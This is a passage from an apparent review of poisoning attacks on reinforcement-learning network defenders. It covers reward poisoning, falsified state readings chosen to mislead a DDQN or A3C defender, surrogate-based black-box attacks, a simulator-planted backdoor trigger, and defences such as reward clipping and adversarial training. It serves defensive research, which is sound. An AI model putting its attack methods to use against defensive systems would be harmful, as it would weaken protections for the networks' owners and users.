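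A year later, Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach from making the agent perform badly to making it adopt a policy the attacker chooses. They report success with limited attack budgets across a range of environments and learning algorithms. This matters for network defense because an intruder may benefit much more from a defender that reliably leaves a particular route open than from one that fails at random.

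The attacker may only need to delay or withhold rewards, without changing their values. According to a survey by Wu and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues did this at random and reduced a DQN to nearly random play in Atari games. A targeted version induced the attacker's chosen action in 75 per cent of the states it targeted. In the toy network, a one-step delay would credit the isolation of laptop 1 with the reward for the defender's previous action. A check on the size or sign of rewards would not detect this, because every recorded value would be genuine.

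Reward poisoning can sometimes work even when the defender's model is frozen. Some newer agents learn "in context", which means they adapt by reading a history of recent states, actions and rewards while their parameters stay fixed. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a set fraction of the rewards in that history while the agent is in use. The attacker sees the true reward before the agent receives a possibly altered version. A network defender built this way could learn the wrong behavior from false rewards without any further training.

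### Clipping and filtering rewards

The defences that use the fewest resources treat a false reward as an outlier. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tried such a defence on a wireless network in which unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones. Their agent aims the transmitter's beams and adjusts a reflecting panel that relays the signal around obstacles. Its reward is essentially the unlicensed users' data rate.

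The attacker in this study waits until the agent's recent rewards are above a threshold, then either inverts each reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. This makes good decisions look bad or mediocre to the agent. With a lower threshold, the attacker changes rewards more often and the agent performs worse. In one setting with a high threshold, shrinking the rewards suppressed learning more than inverting them did.

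The defence first clips each reward to the range from −2 to 2. It then compares the clipped reward with the mean of previously accepted rewards, starting from ten that it assumes to be clean. If the reward is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, the defence discards the whole experience. Against inverted rewards, the agent with this defence kept a higher and steadier data rate than the agent without it, and a strict limit of one standard deviation worked well.

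Suppose, using invented numbers, that clean rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter accepts anything within two standard deviations, from 1.1 to 1.9. An inverted reward of −1.5 gets through the clipping, but the filter removes it. If the attacker instead shrinks the reward by multiplying it by 0.8, the result is 1.2, which the filter accepts. Tashman and Cherkaoui demonstrate the defence only against inversion, although shrinking was the more damaging attack in one of their comparisons. An attacker could also shift the rewards gradually, and the accepted mean with them, much as "boiling frog" poisoning does to a traffic detector. And because the filter discards experiences instead of repairing them, an attacker who inverts every good reward can still deprive the agent of its best examples.

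Inversion is unusually easy to spot in a wireless network, because a data rate can't be negative. The SDN defender's rewards are harder to screen because both the original and flipped values lie between −1 and 1, so clipping to that range has no effect on the attack. Filtering outliers could harm the defender. Under the illustrative rule for the toy network, most rewards are positive, and losing the critical server gives a reward of −1. If recent rewards average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a filter at two standard deviations accepts values from 0.3 to 1.1. It would discard a correct −1, the reward the defender most needs to learn from, but accept the +1 that an attacker could put in its place.

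The SDN defender has a better check. Its reward is calculated from things it can observe, so a defender that recalculates the reward from its own readings would notice a flipped sign at once. To get past that check, the attacker has to falsify the readings as well.

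## What happens when the attacker falsifies the states the defender sees?

Han and colleagues' second attack corrupts the readings that the defender uses to learn, act and calculate its reward. After each of the defender's actions, the attacker reports one clean node as compromised and one compromised node as clean. When the attacker had access to the defender's model and could falsify any node's reading, the average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN defender and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C defender.

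### How the attack chooses two nodes

The attacker intercepts each experience (*s*, *a*, *s'*, *r*) before the defender sees the new state *s'*. It first finds the action the defender would take next, which for DDQN is the action with the highest Q-value in the true *s'*. It then flips each node's status in turn, recalculates the Q-value of that action, and restores the status. It picks the compromised node that lowers the Q-value most when reported as clean (a false negative) and the clean node that lowers it most when reported as compromised (a false positive). It flips both and passes the altered state to the defender. Against A3C, it uses the probability of the action instead of the Q-value.

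In an example network, two laptops and a printer connect to a file server, which connects to the critical server. The attacker started on laptop 1 and has just taken over the file server while the defender waited. The true readings for laptop 1, laptop 2, the printer and the file server are 1 0 0 1. The defender should now isolate and patch the file server before the attacker reaches the critical server. The table gives invented Q-values for that move.

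| False reading | State the defender would see | Q-value of isolating the file server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 0 1 | 1.6 |
| Laptop 1 reported as clean | 0 0 0 1 | 1.5 |
| File server reported as clean | 1 0 0 0 | 0.7 |
| Laptop 2 reported as compromised | 1 1 0 1 | 1.2 |
| Printer reported as compromised | 1 0 1 1 | 1.4 |

The attacker hides the compromise of the file server and raises a false alarm about laptop 2, so the defender sees 1 1 0 0, meaning two infected laptops and a safe file server. Suppose isolating the file server is worth 0.5 in this state and isolating laptop 1 is worth 1.9. The defender isolates laptop 1, and the attacker moves from the file server to the critical server. The number of machines reported as compromised is still two, so a check on the total would not detect the falsification.

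Because the attack tests each node separately, it can miss the best pair. If hiding the file server and flagging the printer together would have lowered the Q-value to 0.3, the attacker would not discover it. Searching over pairs would take little computation. At the start of the 2018 experiment, pairing each of the three compromised nodes with each of the 29 clean ones gives 87 pairs to try, compared with 32 single flips.

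Han and colleagues also describe the attacker's objective in two different ways. In their text, the indiscriminate attack minimises the highest Q-value of any action in the false state. In their algorithm and their follow-up paper, the attack instead lowers the false state's Q-value for the action that is best in the true state. Under the first definition, the attack can lower the Q-values of all the actions, but the defender may still pick the right one because its Q-value is still the highest. The second definition doesn't check that another action's Q-value has overtaken the right one's either. This is less of a problem against A3C, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so whatever probability the right action loses, the others gain.

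### Blocking a good action or inducing a bad one

The attack on the toy network is indiscriminate, so it blocks whichever action the defender currently prefers. Early in training that action may be poor, and blocking it may do no harm. The targeted version avoids this problem by always blocking the action that a fully trained defender would take.

The averages of 3.3 and 4.9 preserved nodes come from the indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker poisons every experience. Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times, and a typical run may not have ended near the average. For example, if every DDQN run had preserved either all 21 nodes or none, an average of 3.3 would mean that about one run in six preserved them all.

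Targeted attacks did more damage than indiscriminate ones, especially against DDQN. When the attacker could choose any nodes, though, the indiscriminate attack had already done so much damage to DDQN that a targeted one could add little.

Han and colleagues also tried to make the defender take a specific bad action at each step, and found this less effective than blocking the right one. They don't explain why, but the number of actions may be the reason. The attacker can block the right action by making the defender rank any one of the 67 others above it, but to induce a particular bad action, it must make the defender rank that action above all 67 others. The attacker has only 87 possible pairs of false readings to choose from at the start of an episode, and perhaps none achieves this. Behzadan and Munir did steer their Pong player, but it had only three moves (up, down and stand still),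 and their attacker could slightly change any of 25,600 pixel values.

An A3C defender is also hard to steer because it picks its actions at random, using the probabilities it has learned. If an attacker raises an action's probability to 0.51, that action becomes the most likely one, but the defender still does something else almost half the time. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) adapted Behzadan and Munir's method to such agents and tried to teach them to go right every time in two control tasks. The method mostly failed, even with much larger changes to the states than Sun and colleagues' own attack needed.

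### Four attacks on the same network

In an appendix to the follow-up study, Han and colleagues compared four attacks on the 32-node network. In each case the attacker had full access to the defender's model and could choose any node.

| Attack | How the attacker chooses | Effect on the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping reward signs | By the gradient of the loss, for about 5 per cent of rewards | Almost none |
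| Random false readings | One false positive and one false negative, at random | Almost none |
| Readings that distort the reward | To lower the reward for the best action and raise it for any other | Less than blocking the best action |
| Readings that block the best action | To lower the Q-value or probability of the best next action | The largest |

The reward-distorting attack was less effective than blocking, even though it requires an attacker who knows the best action in every state. In the follow-up's reward formula, each newly compromised node lowers the reward, so a false alarm can make a good move look as if it had let the attacker spread. The attack may have been weaker because readings chosen for their effect on the reward can leave the defender's next decision unchanged, so the defender keeps acting sensibly and collecting useful experiences.

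The attacker flipped only about 5 per cent of the rewards but could falsify the state in every experience, so the failure of the flips is weak evidence that poisoning rewards does less harm than poisoning states. Xu and colleagues, whose better-designed reward attacks did cripple deep learners, argue that state poisoning could in principle exploit the same vulnerability. The three state attacks can be compared more fairly because each adds one false positive and one false negative at a time. The difference in effect between random false readings and those that block the best action therefore comes entirely from the choice of nodes.

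Random readings probably did so little because the errors kept changing. At the start of an episode, any given clean node has a 1 in 29 chance of a false alarm, and each of the three footholds disappears from about a third of the readings. No single error recurs often enough for the defender to learn a consistent false pattern from it. The link readings, which the attacker doesn't falsify, may also have helped. They show which nodes the defender has isolated, and because the attacker starts from the same three nodes each time, the defender could learn much of its four-move sequence from the links.

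Random errors aren't always this harmless. Pattanaik and colleagues damaged deep reinforcement learners by adding random noise to the state. Han and colleagues note that this conflicts with their own result, and they point to differences in the states, actions and attack design.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes a program for training network attackers and defenders, reports a more recent conflicting result. Its defenders watch for signs of individual attack steps, such as someone reading protected data on a machine, and respond by restricting a machine's connections or shutting it off. A defender trained without errors averaged a return of −6,501 when its readings were accurate. With a 1 per cent chance of error in each reading, the same defender averaged −62,453, not far above the −81,336 of a defender that did nothing. A defender trained with the same error rate did only slightly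 better, averaging −60,355.

These errors occurred while the trained defenders were in use, so they were not poisoning. The simulator's rules also gave the defenders no way to reverse a shutdown, whereas the defender in Han and colleagues' network can reconnect a node. Even in the smaller networks used for training, there were about three false alarms per time step, and each test ran for at least 500 steps, so a defender that trusted every alarm could have shut down most of the network. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a defender trained with noise beat a simple hand-written rule in a more realistic environment, but the researchers judged it far from practical, mainly because it was so sensitive to false alerts.

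Random falsification can also work as poisoning if the attacker makes the random choice once and sticks to it. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an attacker who picks one random relabelling of all the states before training and applies it throughout. In the toy network, 1 0 0 1 might always appear as 1 1 0 0. Such errors never average out, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the environment works. For random attacks of this general kind, Lu and colleagues prove that the learner's expected shortfall *R* satisfies

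$$R \ge \varepsilon P_e$$

where ε is the least that following a wrong policy can cost, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that even the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong. If the attack leaves the learner with two equally likely environments, *P<sub>e</sub>* is one half and the learner loses at least ε/2 on average, even if it knows how the attacker operates. The proof assumes that each environment calls for a different policy. Relabelling also takes far more control than Han and colleagues' attack, because the attacker has to replace whole states instead of two readings.

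### Why a false state is so damaging

In the earlier five-machine example, a false next state made a good move look worse. It can also make a bad move look better. In the four-node network, the defender had just waited while the attacker took over the file server. Under the illustrative reward rule, with four nodes connected and two compromised, its reward is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, and the false readings give the same reward. The best action is worth 1.6 in the true state, which gives a target of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.94. In the false state it is worth 1.9, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.21. The defender therefore overestimates the value of waiting, because the false state hides the harm that waiting caused.

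A false state can in principle move the target much further than a flipped reward can. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a flip changes the target by at most 2. At γ = 0.9, a state's value can lie between −10 and 10, so a false next state could change the target by up to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, found a similar difference in simulated robots that learned from stored data. They added random noise to 30 per cent of the records, corrupting the states, actions, rewards or next states in separate tests. Corrupting the rewards barely changed the distribution of the learning targets, but corrupting the next states made extreme targets much more common. One learning algorithm performed well with corrupted states, actions or rewards but poorly with corrupted next states.

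The defender also acts on the false state, which distorts its later experiences too. Its record of losing the critical server begins with the false state 1 1 0 0, so it learns that isolating an infected laptop is disastrous when the file server is safe. It also gathers no experience of isolating a compromised file server, the move it most needs to learn.

This feedback also makes the attacker's job harder. As Sun and colleagues point out, an attacker who poisons an online learner can't see the data the learner will gather later. An action that looks bad now may still lead to better results. In their experiments, random changes to rewards often did little harm and sometimes helped the learner.

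Corrupted records can harm an agent even when it sees the true state as it acts. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studied agents that learn first from stored data and then online. They corrupted the records in both phases but left the agent's live view of the environment intact. The corruption made the agents give small probabilities to many poor actions, so they wasted time exploring them. An A3C defender also acts on learned probabilities, so it could waste time in the same way, as well as being misled about the current state.

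Attacking the states is not always most effective, however. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose in each round of training whether to alter the states, the actions or the rewards, based on where the learner was most vulnerable. This attacker could do significantly more damage than one who always altered the same thing.

### Do the false readings continue during scoring?

Han and colleagues say that the attacker falsifies readings during training, but they don't specify in either study whether the false readings stop before the preserved nodes are counted. If the readings are accurate by then, the drop from 21 nodes to 3.3 comes entirely from what the defender learned. If the false readings continue, some of the drop may come from the defender being deceived as it chooses an action, which would hurt even a perfectly trained defender. In the toy network, for example, such a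 defender would isolate a laptop if it saw 1 1 0 0.

Their stated aim is to make the trained model choose worse actions, which suggests that they scored it on accurate readings. But they also assume that the defender keeps learning while in use, and such a defender has no separate scoring stage. Whether the defender was poisoned or only deceived matters to whoever runs the network, because a deceived defender recovers as soon as its readings are accurate again, while a poisoned one needs retraining.

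Continued false readings could also make the measured damage smaller. In an extreme case, the relabelling attack of Lu and colleagues, a defender trained on relabelled states could do well as long as the relabelling lasted, because it would have learned the right action for each label. It would fail only when the readings became accurate. A defender trained under Han and colleagues' attack may likewise have adapted to some of the false readings.

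He et al. avoid the ambiguity by stating that their agents learn from corrupted data and are evaluated in a clean environment. Testing one SDN defender trained on clean data and another trained on poisoned data, each with both accurate and false readings, would separate the two effects.

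## How much must the attacker know and control?

The attack that reduced the number of nodes the DDQN defender preserved from 21 to 3.3 relied on an attacker who could read the defender's model, falsify the status of any node and tamper with every experience. A real intruder would probably lack these advantages. Han and colleagues restricted them one at a time on the 32-node network, and each restriction weakened the attack without stopping it. In their follow-up study, they also hid a large part of the network from the attacker.

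### Falsifying only four nodes

The unlimited attack changes only two readings per step, but it chooses different nodes during an episode, so the attacker needs control over the readings of many nodes. Han and colleagues considered this unrealistic. They counted how often the unlimited attack had chosen each node, then restricted the attacker to two nodes for false positives and two for false negatives, from among those chosen most often.

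Against DDQN, the attacker could raise false alarms about nodes 3.5 and 4.1 and hide nodes 2.7 and 3.6. Node 4.1 replaced node 3.4, a more frequent choice, because otherwise both false alarms would have been at direct neighbours of the critical server. Against A3C, the attacker could raise false alarms about nodes 1.3 and 3.5 and hide nodes 2.7 and 1.5.

With these limits, the defenders still preserved on average fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack, or fewer than 11 for DDQN and fewer than 10 for A3C. Limiting the false negatives weakened the attack more than limiting the false positives did.

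The choice of nodes may explain this difference. The attacker could hide only nodes among the three it held from the start, so it couldn't hide its later progress. In the toy network with the printer, hiding the newly compromised file server lowered the Q-value of the right move from 1.6 to 0.7, but hiding just laptop 1, the attacker's first foothold, lowered it only to 1.5. The attacker can also run out of nodes to hide. The trained DDQN defender begins by isolating and patching node 3.6, which leaves only node 2.7 to hide.

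### Replacing the defender's model with a surrogate

For the black-box attacks, Han and colleagues trained surrogate defenders with a different number of hidden layers from the target and used them to choose the readings. Some surrogates used the target's algorithm, while others used DDQN against an A3C target or A3C against a DDQN target. Even when the algorithms differed, these attacks were only slightly less effective than white-box attacks with the same node limits. The results for targeted attacks were similar.

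A surrogate can work well even if its Q-values are far from the defender's, because the attacker only needs to know which false readings do the most damage. Suppose a surrogate for the toy network gives isolating the file server a Q-value of 3.1 when the readings are true. The Q-value falls to 2.9 if laptop 1 falsely appears clean and to 1.8 if the file server does. It falls to 2.5 with a false alarm about laptop 2 and to 2.4 with one about the printer. The attacker would still hide the file server, as it would with full access. It would also flag the printer instead of laptop 2. This is a small mistake, because flagging the printer alone lowers the real defender's Q-value to 1.4, while flagging laptop 2 alone would lower it to 1.2.

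An attack that uses a fully trained surrogate may even have an advantage over the indiscriminate white-box attack, which can waste effort early in training by blocking poor actions. The surrogate instead blocks the action it would take itself, which is probably close to the best one. This makes the black-box attack resemble the more damaging targeted attack, and could make up for some of the surrogate's errors.

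The comparison also makes the surrogate's task easy, because both attackers choose from the same short list of nodes. Against DDQN, the list leaves four possible pairs of false readings at the start of an episode, compared with 87 in the unlimited attack. Han and colleagues obtained the list by running unlimited attacks with full access to the defender's model, so a black-box attacker who uses the list benefits from white-box knowledge.

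Han and colleagues do not report two tests that would show how much the surrogate contributes. One is a black-box attack that can falsify any node, and the other is an attack that picks nodes at random from the short list. Falsifying random nodes had almost no effect when the attacker drew them from the whole network, but it might do much more harm when the attacker draws only from nodes already known to cause damage when falsified.

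### Tampering with only the first three steps

Han and colleagues also limited the attacker to the first three steps of each training episode, while keeping the limits on nodes. They tested a black-box attack on DDQN, using an A3C surrogate, and a white-box attack on A3C. Both attacks were weaker than without the time limit but still effective.

Each defender in this network needs only four moves, so an attacker limited to the first three steps of an episode can still affect most of the important decisions. The attacker falsifies the state that follows each action, so the defender sees a false state when it chooses its second, third and fourth moves, but not its first. The same limit would probably weaken the attack more in a network where a good defence takes dozens of moves.

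The attacker also has to be present in every episode, starting with the first. An intruder who arrives after the defender has trained for months would have to undo that training, which this experiment doesn't test.

### Seeing a third or half of the network

In the follow-up, Han and colleagues showed the attacker only part of the 100-node network, either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links.

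The attacker trained a DDQN surrogate on the part of the network it could see and used the surrogate against both DDQN and A3C defenders. If the surrogate encodes the network as the defender does, it receives 80 or 131 of the defender's 272 bits. The attacker could create false positives at four, six or eight nodes and false negatives at two. Allowing more false negatives made no obvious difference. At each step, the attacker added one or two false readings of each kind.

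Many of the attacks succeeded against both algorithms, either by compromising the critical server or by reducing the number of preserved nodes. In the strongest version, the attacker saw 51 nodes, had eight candidates for false alarms and added two false readings of each kind per step. This attack compromised the critical server in almost every run.

A partial map of the network limits the attacker less than one might expect. The attacker can spread only through links it knows, so every infection happens inside the part of the network that the surrogate has learned. The unseen nodes matter mainly because the defender loses points when it cuts them off from the critical server, and the surrogate can't include nodes missing from the attacker's map in that penalty. Han and colleagues left the case where the attacker discovers more of the network as it spreads for later work.

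The attacks were generally more effective when the attacker saw 51 nodes, and in most comparisons the defender preserved far fewer nodes. Han and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's surrogate model, which resembles the defender's more closely when the attacker sees more of the network. This is plausible, but two other things also changed. Even without tampering, the best defence preserves ten fewer nodes in the 51-node case, so poisoning doesn't explain that part of any difference. An attacker who knows more links also has more routes to the critical server, so each of the defender's mistakes may do more damage. Researchers could isolate the surrogate's effect by keeping the attacker's routes the same and varying only the part of the map on which the surrogate trains.

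### When one false alarm does more harm than two

When the attacker had six candidates for false alarms, adding one false reading of each kind per step did more damage than adding two, for both defenders and both maps. Han and colleagues explain that the attacker probably poisons more steps when it adds fewer false readings at a time. They also say that a short list of candidates limits both the attacker's choice of nodes and the number of steps it can poison.

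They don't describe how the attacker runs out of candidates. Each false alarm may use up a node for the rest of the episode, for example because the defender isolates it. The table shows what would follow from this assumption.

| Candidates for false alarms | False alarms per step | Steps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |

In the case with 51 visible nodes, the best defence takes five moves. Poisoning six steps would cover all five, while poisoning three would leave the defender some decisions based on accurate readings. The strongest attack, with eight candidates and two false alarms per step, would poison only four steps, so the number of poisoned steps can't be the only factor. Two false readings in a step do more damage than one, but the attacker needs enough candidates to keep adding them.

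This result helps an intruder who controls the readings of only a few machines, because it favours spreading the false readings across the episode. It also means a defender's owner can't judge the danger from the number of false readings in a single step.

### Is a secret model any protection?

Han and colleagues conclude from the follow-up that keeping the model secret is not an effective countermeasure, because the attacks worked without access to it. Their experiments support this for the defender's parameters and the number of layers in its neural network, but less well for the choice of algorithm. The experiments don't test keeping the rest of the system secret too.

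The short lists of candidate nodes raise doubt about whether an attacker can succeed without knowing the defender's algorithm. In the follow-up, Han and colleagues again found the candidates by first running the attack with no limits on which nodes it could choose. They report that the lists differed for DDQN and A3C, although the attacker used the same kind of surrogate against both. The attacker's choices must therefore have depended on how each defender behaved during the trial attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's algorithm wouldn't know which list applies, and would have to rehearse on the real defender or a close copy. The 2018 lists also differed, and in the targeted attacks node 4.1 was a useful false positive against DDQN but a useful false negative against A3C.

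Han and colleagues' attacker also knows much more than "black-box" suggests. It reads each experience before the defender does and can train a surrogate on the same task. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, defines a black-box attacker as one without access to the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and a grey-box attacker as one with partial knowledge of them. By that definition, this attacker is grey-box. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, notes that Behzadan and Munir's Pong attacker likewise had complete access to the training environment.

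Recent studies of other learning agents, most of them on evasion rather than poisoning, confirm that attacks transfer, but how well depends on the attack and the target. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on agents that play Atari games. The researchers trained it on 40,000 recorded games from one, two or three kinds of substitute agent. In Pong and Qbert, the choice of substitutes made little difference to the attack's final strength, though training on several took longer to give stable results. In intrusion detection, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, used full access to one detector to compute a single change that makes many malicious traffic flows look harmless. The same change also fooled detectors with other architectures.

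Attacks transferred less reliably between algorithms in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), which tested robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The attacks were generally strongest when the attacker's model used the same algorithm as the victim. Attacks built with a different algorithm still beat random changes in most cases, but two of the algorithms tended to resist them better than the others. Hiding the algorithm such a robot uses would therefore weaken attacks somewhat.

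In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a real robot car to measure how much less effective attacks are without access to the car's model. The attacker altered the car's processed sensor readings to make it break speed and turning limits or leave the track. One attack tried to change the car's actions as much as possible. It made the car fail in 83.9 per cent of steps with access to the car's own model, but in only 34.7 per cent with a surrogate model, counting all the steps lost after the car left the track. A second attack tried to bring about unsafe situations, which it had learned to recognise from recordings of safe driving. Its failure rate fell less, from 81.9 to 65.2 per cent, and that drop could be due to chance, since there were only five runs with access to the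 model.

An attack that targets something in the task itself may therefore lose less effectiveness without access to the victim's model than one that only tries to disturb the model's output. Han and colleagues' attack has a similar advantage. The best moves depend mostly on the network and the attacker's starting point, so any competent surrogate model will produce roughly the same ones.

Fan and colleagues also found that, in simulation, recordings of another controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the damage from the two sources. This suggests that logs from a second defender on the same network could be as useful to an attacker as the target's own logs. But the attacker also needed a matching environment in which to train its surrogate, and they did not test transfer to a different task or to an environment that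 behaves differently. An intruder who trains a surrogate on the wrong network might do much worse.

According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacker who can't train in the victim's environment needs at least a set of the victim's observations paired with its actions to build a surrogate. For the SDN defender, the network map, the reward formula and the logs of past decisions may therefore be more worth protecting than the neural network's parameters.

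Secrecy of this kind also has limits. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write attack programs using only what an intruder could observe in earlier attacks. These programs lowered the scores of four fully trained cyber-defenders by an average of 628 per cent.

An attacker with enough control over training also doesn't need a surrogate. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a malicious developer who supplies the simulator in which an agent trains. The simulator occasionally shows the agent a pattern called the trigger. If the agent responds with the action the developer wants, training continues normally. If it doesn't, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones, which lead to poor rewards in almost any task. The agent learns to take the developer's chosen action when it sees the trigger,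 and otherwise behaves well.

The developer needs no access to the agent's model and never sees its rewards. The attack worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and one poisoned agent still responded to the trigger when the researchers moved the agent to a real robot. Han and colleagues' attacker controls much less. It can change only a few readings, so it depends more on knowing which ones to change.

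## Does adversarial training make the defender harder to poison?

There is little evidence that adversarial training makes the defender harder to poison. Han and colleagues made their DDQN defender much less vulnerable to one attack on the 32-node network by slightly raising some of its rewards, but the same method did not work well on their 100-node network. A later experiment pitted poisoned SDN defenders against a learning attacker, but did not test whether this training had made them more resistant to poisoning. Most recent research trains defenders against stronger opponents, which is a different problem from protecting them against corrupted training data.

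### Three methods with one name

The term "adversarial training" comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from correctly labelled examples. The trainer slightly alters an image *x* with the label *y* to make *x\**, then adds (*x\**, *y*) to the training set. The label is still correct because the alteration is too small to change what the image shows. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent for reinforcement learning as training agents on perturbed inputs. In reinforcement learning, an experience has a reward instead of a correct label, so an agent can learn the right response to an altered observation only if the reward still reflects what really happened.

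Another method adjusts the training signal, rather than the observations, to offset the harm an expected attack would do. Han and colleagues tested a defence of this kind in 2018. In a third method, the agent trains against an opponent that is learning to beat it.

The survey by Wu and colleagues shows how broadly the term is used. Under the same heading, it lists a system for routing SDN traffic in which "adversarial" refers to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that compete to produce realistic artificial data. With this data, the routing agent needs to interact with the real network less often.

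### Training on altered observations

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQNs on the video games Pong and Breakout until they played at or near their best. An attacker with full access to each DQN then altered each screen with probability *p*, choosing tiny changes that would make the agent pick a wrong move. The attacker could not change the score, so the agent's rewards stayed accurate.

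When the attacker altered 20 or 40 per cent of the screens, the agents' scores fell to a low point and then recovered. At 80 or 100 per cent, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended.

The researchers then ran new tests on the trained agents. On unaltered screens, the agents that had recovered played almost as well as one that had never been attacked, while the others played far worse. When the attacker altered every screen, agents that had trained under attack did better than one that had not, so the training had made them more robust, at least to alterations of the same kind and size.

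Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay buffer holds enough altered experiences for the agent to learn from them. This could explain the delay before recovery, but not the failures at 80 and 100 per cent, where the buffer fills with altered experiences faster. The agent may also need a steady supply of unaltered experiences. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) reports the same pattern for a DQN that balances a pole on a cart. At the two higher rates, the agent's performance peaked early and then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began, which is how long the agent took to overwrite every unaltered experience in its buffer.

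A network defender under attack has less to learn from than these game players did. In the strongest attack on the 32-node network, the attacker falsified the state in every experience, and the defender calculated its reward from the false readings. Despite training on attacked observations throughout, the defender preserved only 3.3 nodes on average.

The timing of the alterations matters as well as the share of experiences altered. The attacks on Pong and Breakout altered experiences at random moments, whereas the attack limited to the first three steps of each episode hit most of the SDN defender's important decisions. An attacker who times the alterations well may prevent recovery with far fewer of them.

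### Raising rewards by 5 per cent

The defence that Han and colleagues tried in 2018 changes an experience if its reward is positive and the defender did not choose the action at random. It replaces the reward *r* with

$$r_{\text{new}} = \min(1.0,\ 1.05\,r)$$

The reasoning is that when poisoning begins, the defender's preferred action is probably still the right one, and a positive reward is further evidence of this. The defence gives that action slightly more credit because the attacker is trying to steer the defender away from it. It ignores random actions because they don't reflect what the defender has learned.

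In the toy network of five machines, the defence raises the reward for isolating laptop 1 from 0.5 to 0.525, and the learning target from 2.3 to 2.325. When the attacker falsified the next state, the target fell to 1.22. With the defence, it would fall to 1.245, so the higher reward restores only 0.025 of the 1.08 that the attack removed.

The increase is always small, peaking at about 0.048 for a reward of about 0.95. A reward of 0.6 becomes 0.63, but a reward of 0.98 is capped at 1.0, and a reward of 1.0 does not change. Over time, the defence also raises the values of later states, but this does little to favour the right action over the others, because every action that leads to those states benefits.

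Han and colleagues tested the method on the DDQN defender against one attack, the indiscriminate white-box attack that could falsify only four nodes. They report that the method made training much less vulnerable. They also found that raising rewards by 5 per cent when there was no attack could delay learning but did not stop the defender from finding the best actions.

They don't explain how such a small change could have such a large effect. Perhaps the restricted attack often left the right action only slightly behind another, so a small increase was enough to put it ahead again. If so, the method would be less effective against the unlimited attack, which can choose more damaging readings. They call the results preliminary and don't report tests of the method against targeted or black-box attacks, or on the A3C defender.

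The method depends on the defender already preferring the right action. If the defender prefers a wrong one, the method strengthens the mistake. A positive reward is a poor safeguard, because a wrong action can earn one too. In the toy network with the printer, waiting was a mistake but still earned 0.5, and false readings raised its target from 1.94 to 2.21. If the defender had come to prefer waiting, the method would have raised the target again, to 2.235. Such a mistaken preference is most likely when the attacker is present from the first episode, before the defender has learned which actions are right.

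In their follow-up study, Han and colleagues say that the method did not work well on the 100-node network. They give no figures or explanation, but their reward formula suggests a possible reason. If its weights are set to 1 and the attacker gains no new nodes, the reward is 1 minus the share of nodes that can't reach the critical server. Suppose the defender's preferred action leaves eight nodes cut off, for a reward of 0.92. A better action, which it tries at random, leaves four cut off, for a reward of 0.96. The defence would raise the first reward to 0.966 and leave the second unchanged, so the worse action would appear better.

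In a network of 32 nodes, each lost connection carries about three times the penalty, so the same 5 per cent hides smaller differences in the number of nodes cut off. A preferred action that cuts off three nodes would appear better than an alternative that cuts off two, but not better than an alternative that cuts off one. This may partly explain why the method suited the smaller network. For the larger one, the group replaced it with an inversion defence, which searches for the false readings and reverses them.

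### Two learning agents on a poisoned network

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, adapted the 2018 state attack to a game between two learning agents. Their network also had 32 machines and 48 visible links, and the attacker had to capture a flag on the critical server. The defender had won every game in their earlier experiments, so this time they let the attacker see the whole network.

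One agent used DDQN and the other used NEC2DQN, or N2D. N2D starts with neural episodic control, which stores experiences in a memory and can repeat a successful strategy as soon as it has found one. Because this memory becomes very large, N2D also trains a DQN and gradually shifts decisions to it. Borchjes and colleagues set this shift to finish after 20 per cent of the turns.

Each agent played as attacker and as defender. The researchers ran ten games for each arrangement with turn limits of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000, first without poisoning and then with it. In the poisoned games, the attacker had access to the defender's model and planted false positives and false negatives in the experiences the defender learned from. The table gives the number of games out of ten that the defender won.

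| Defender | Attacker | Turn limit | Wins without poisoning | Wins with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
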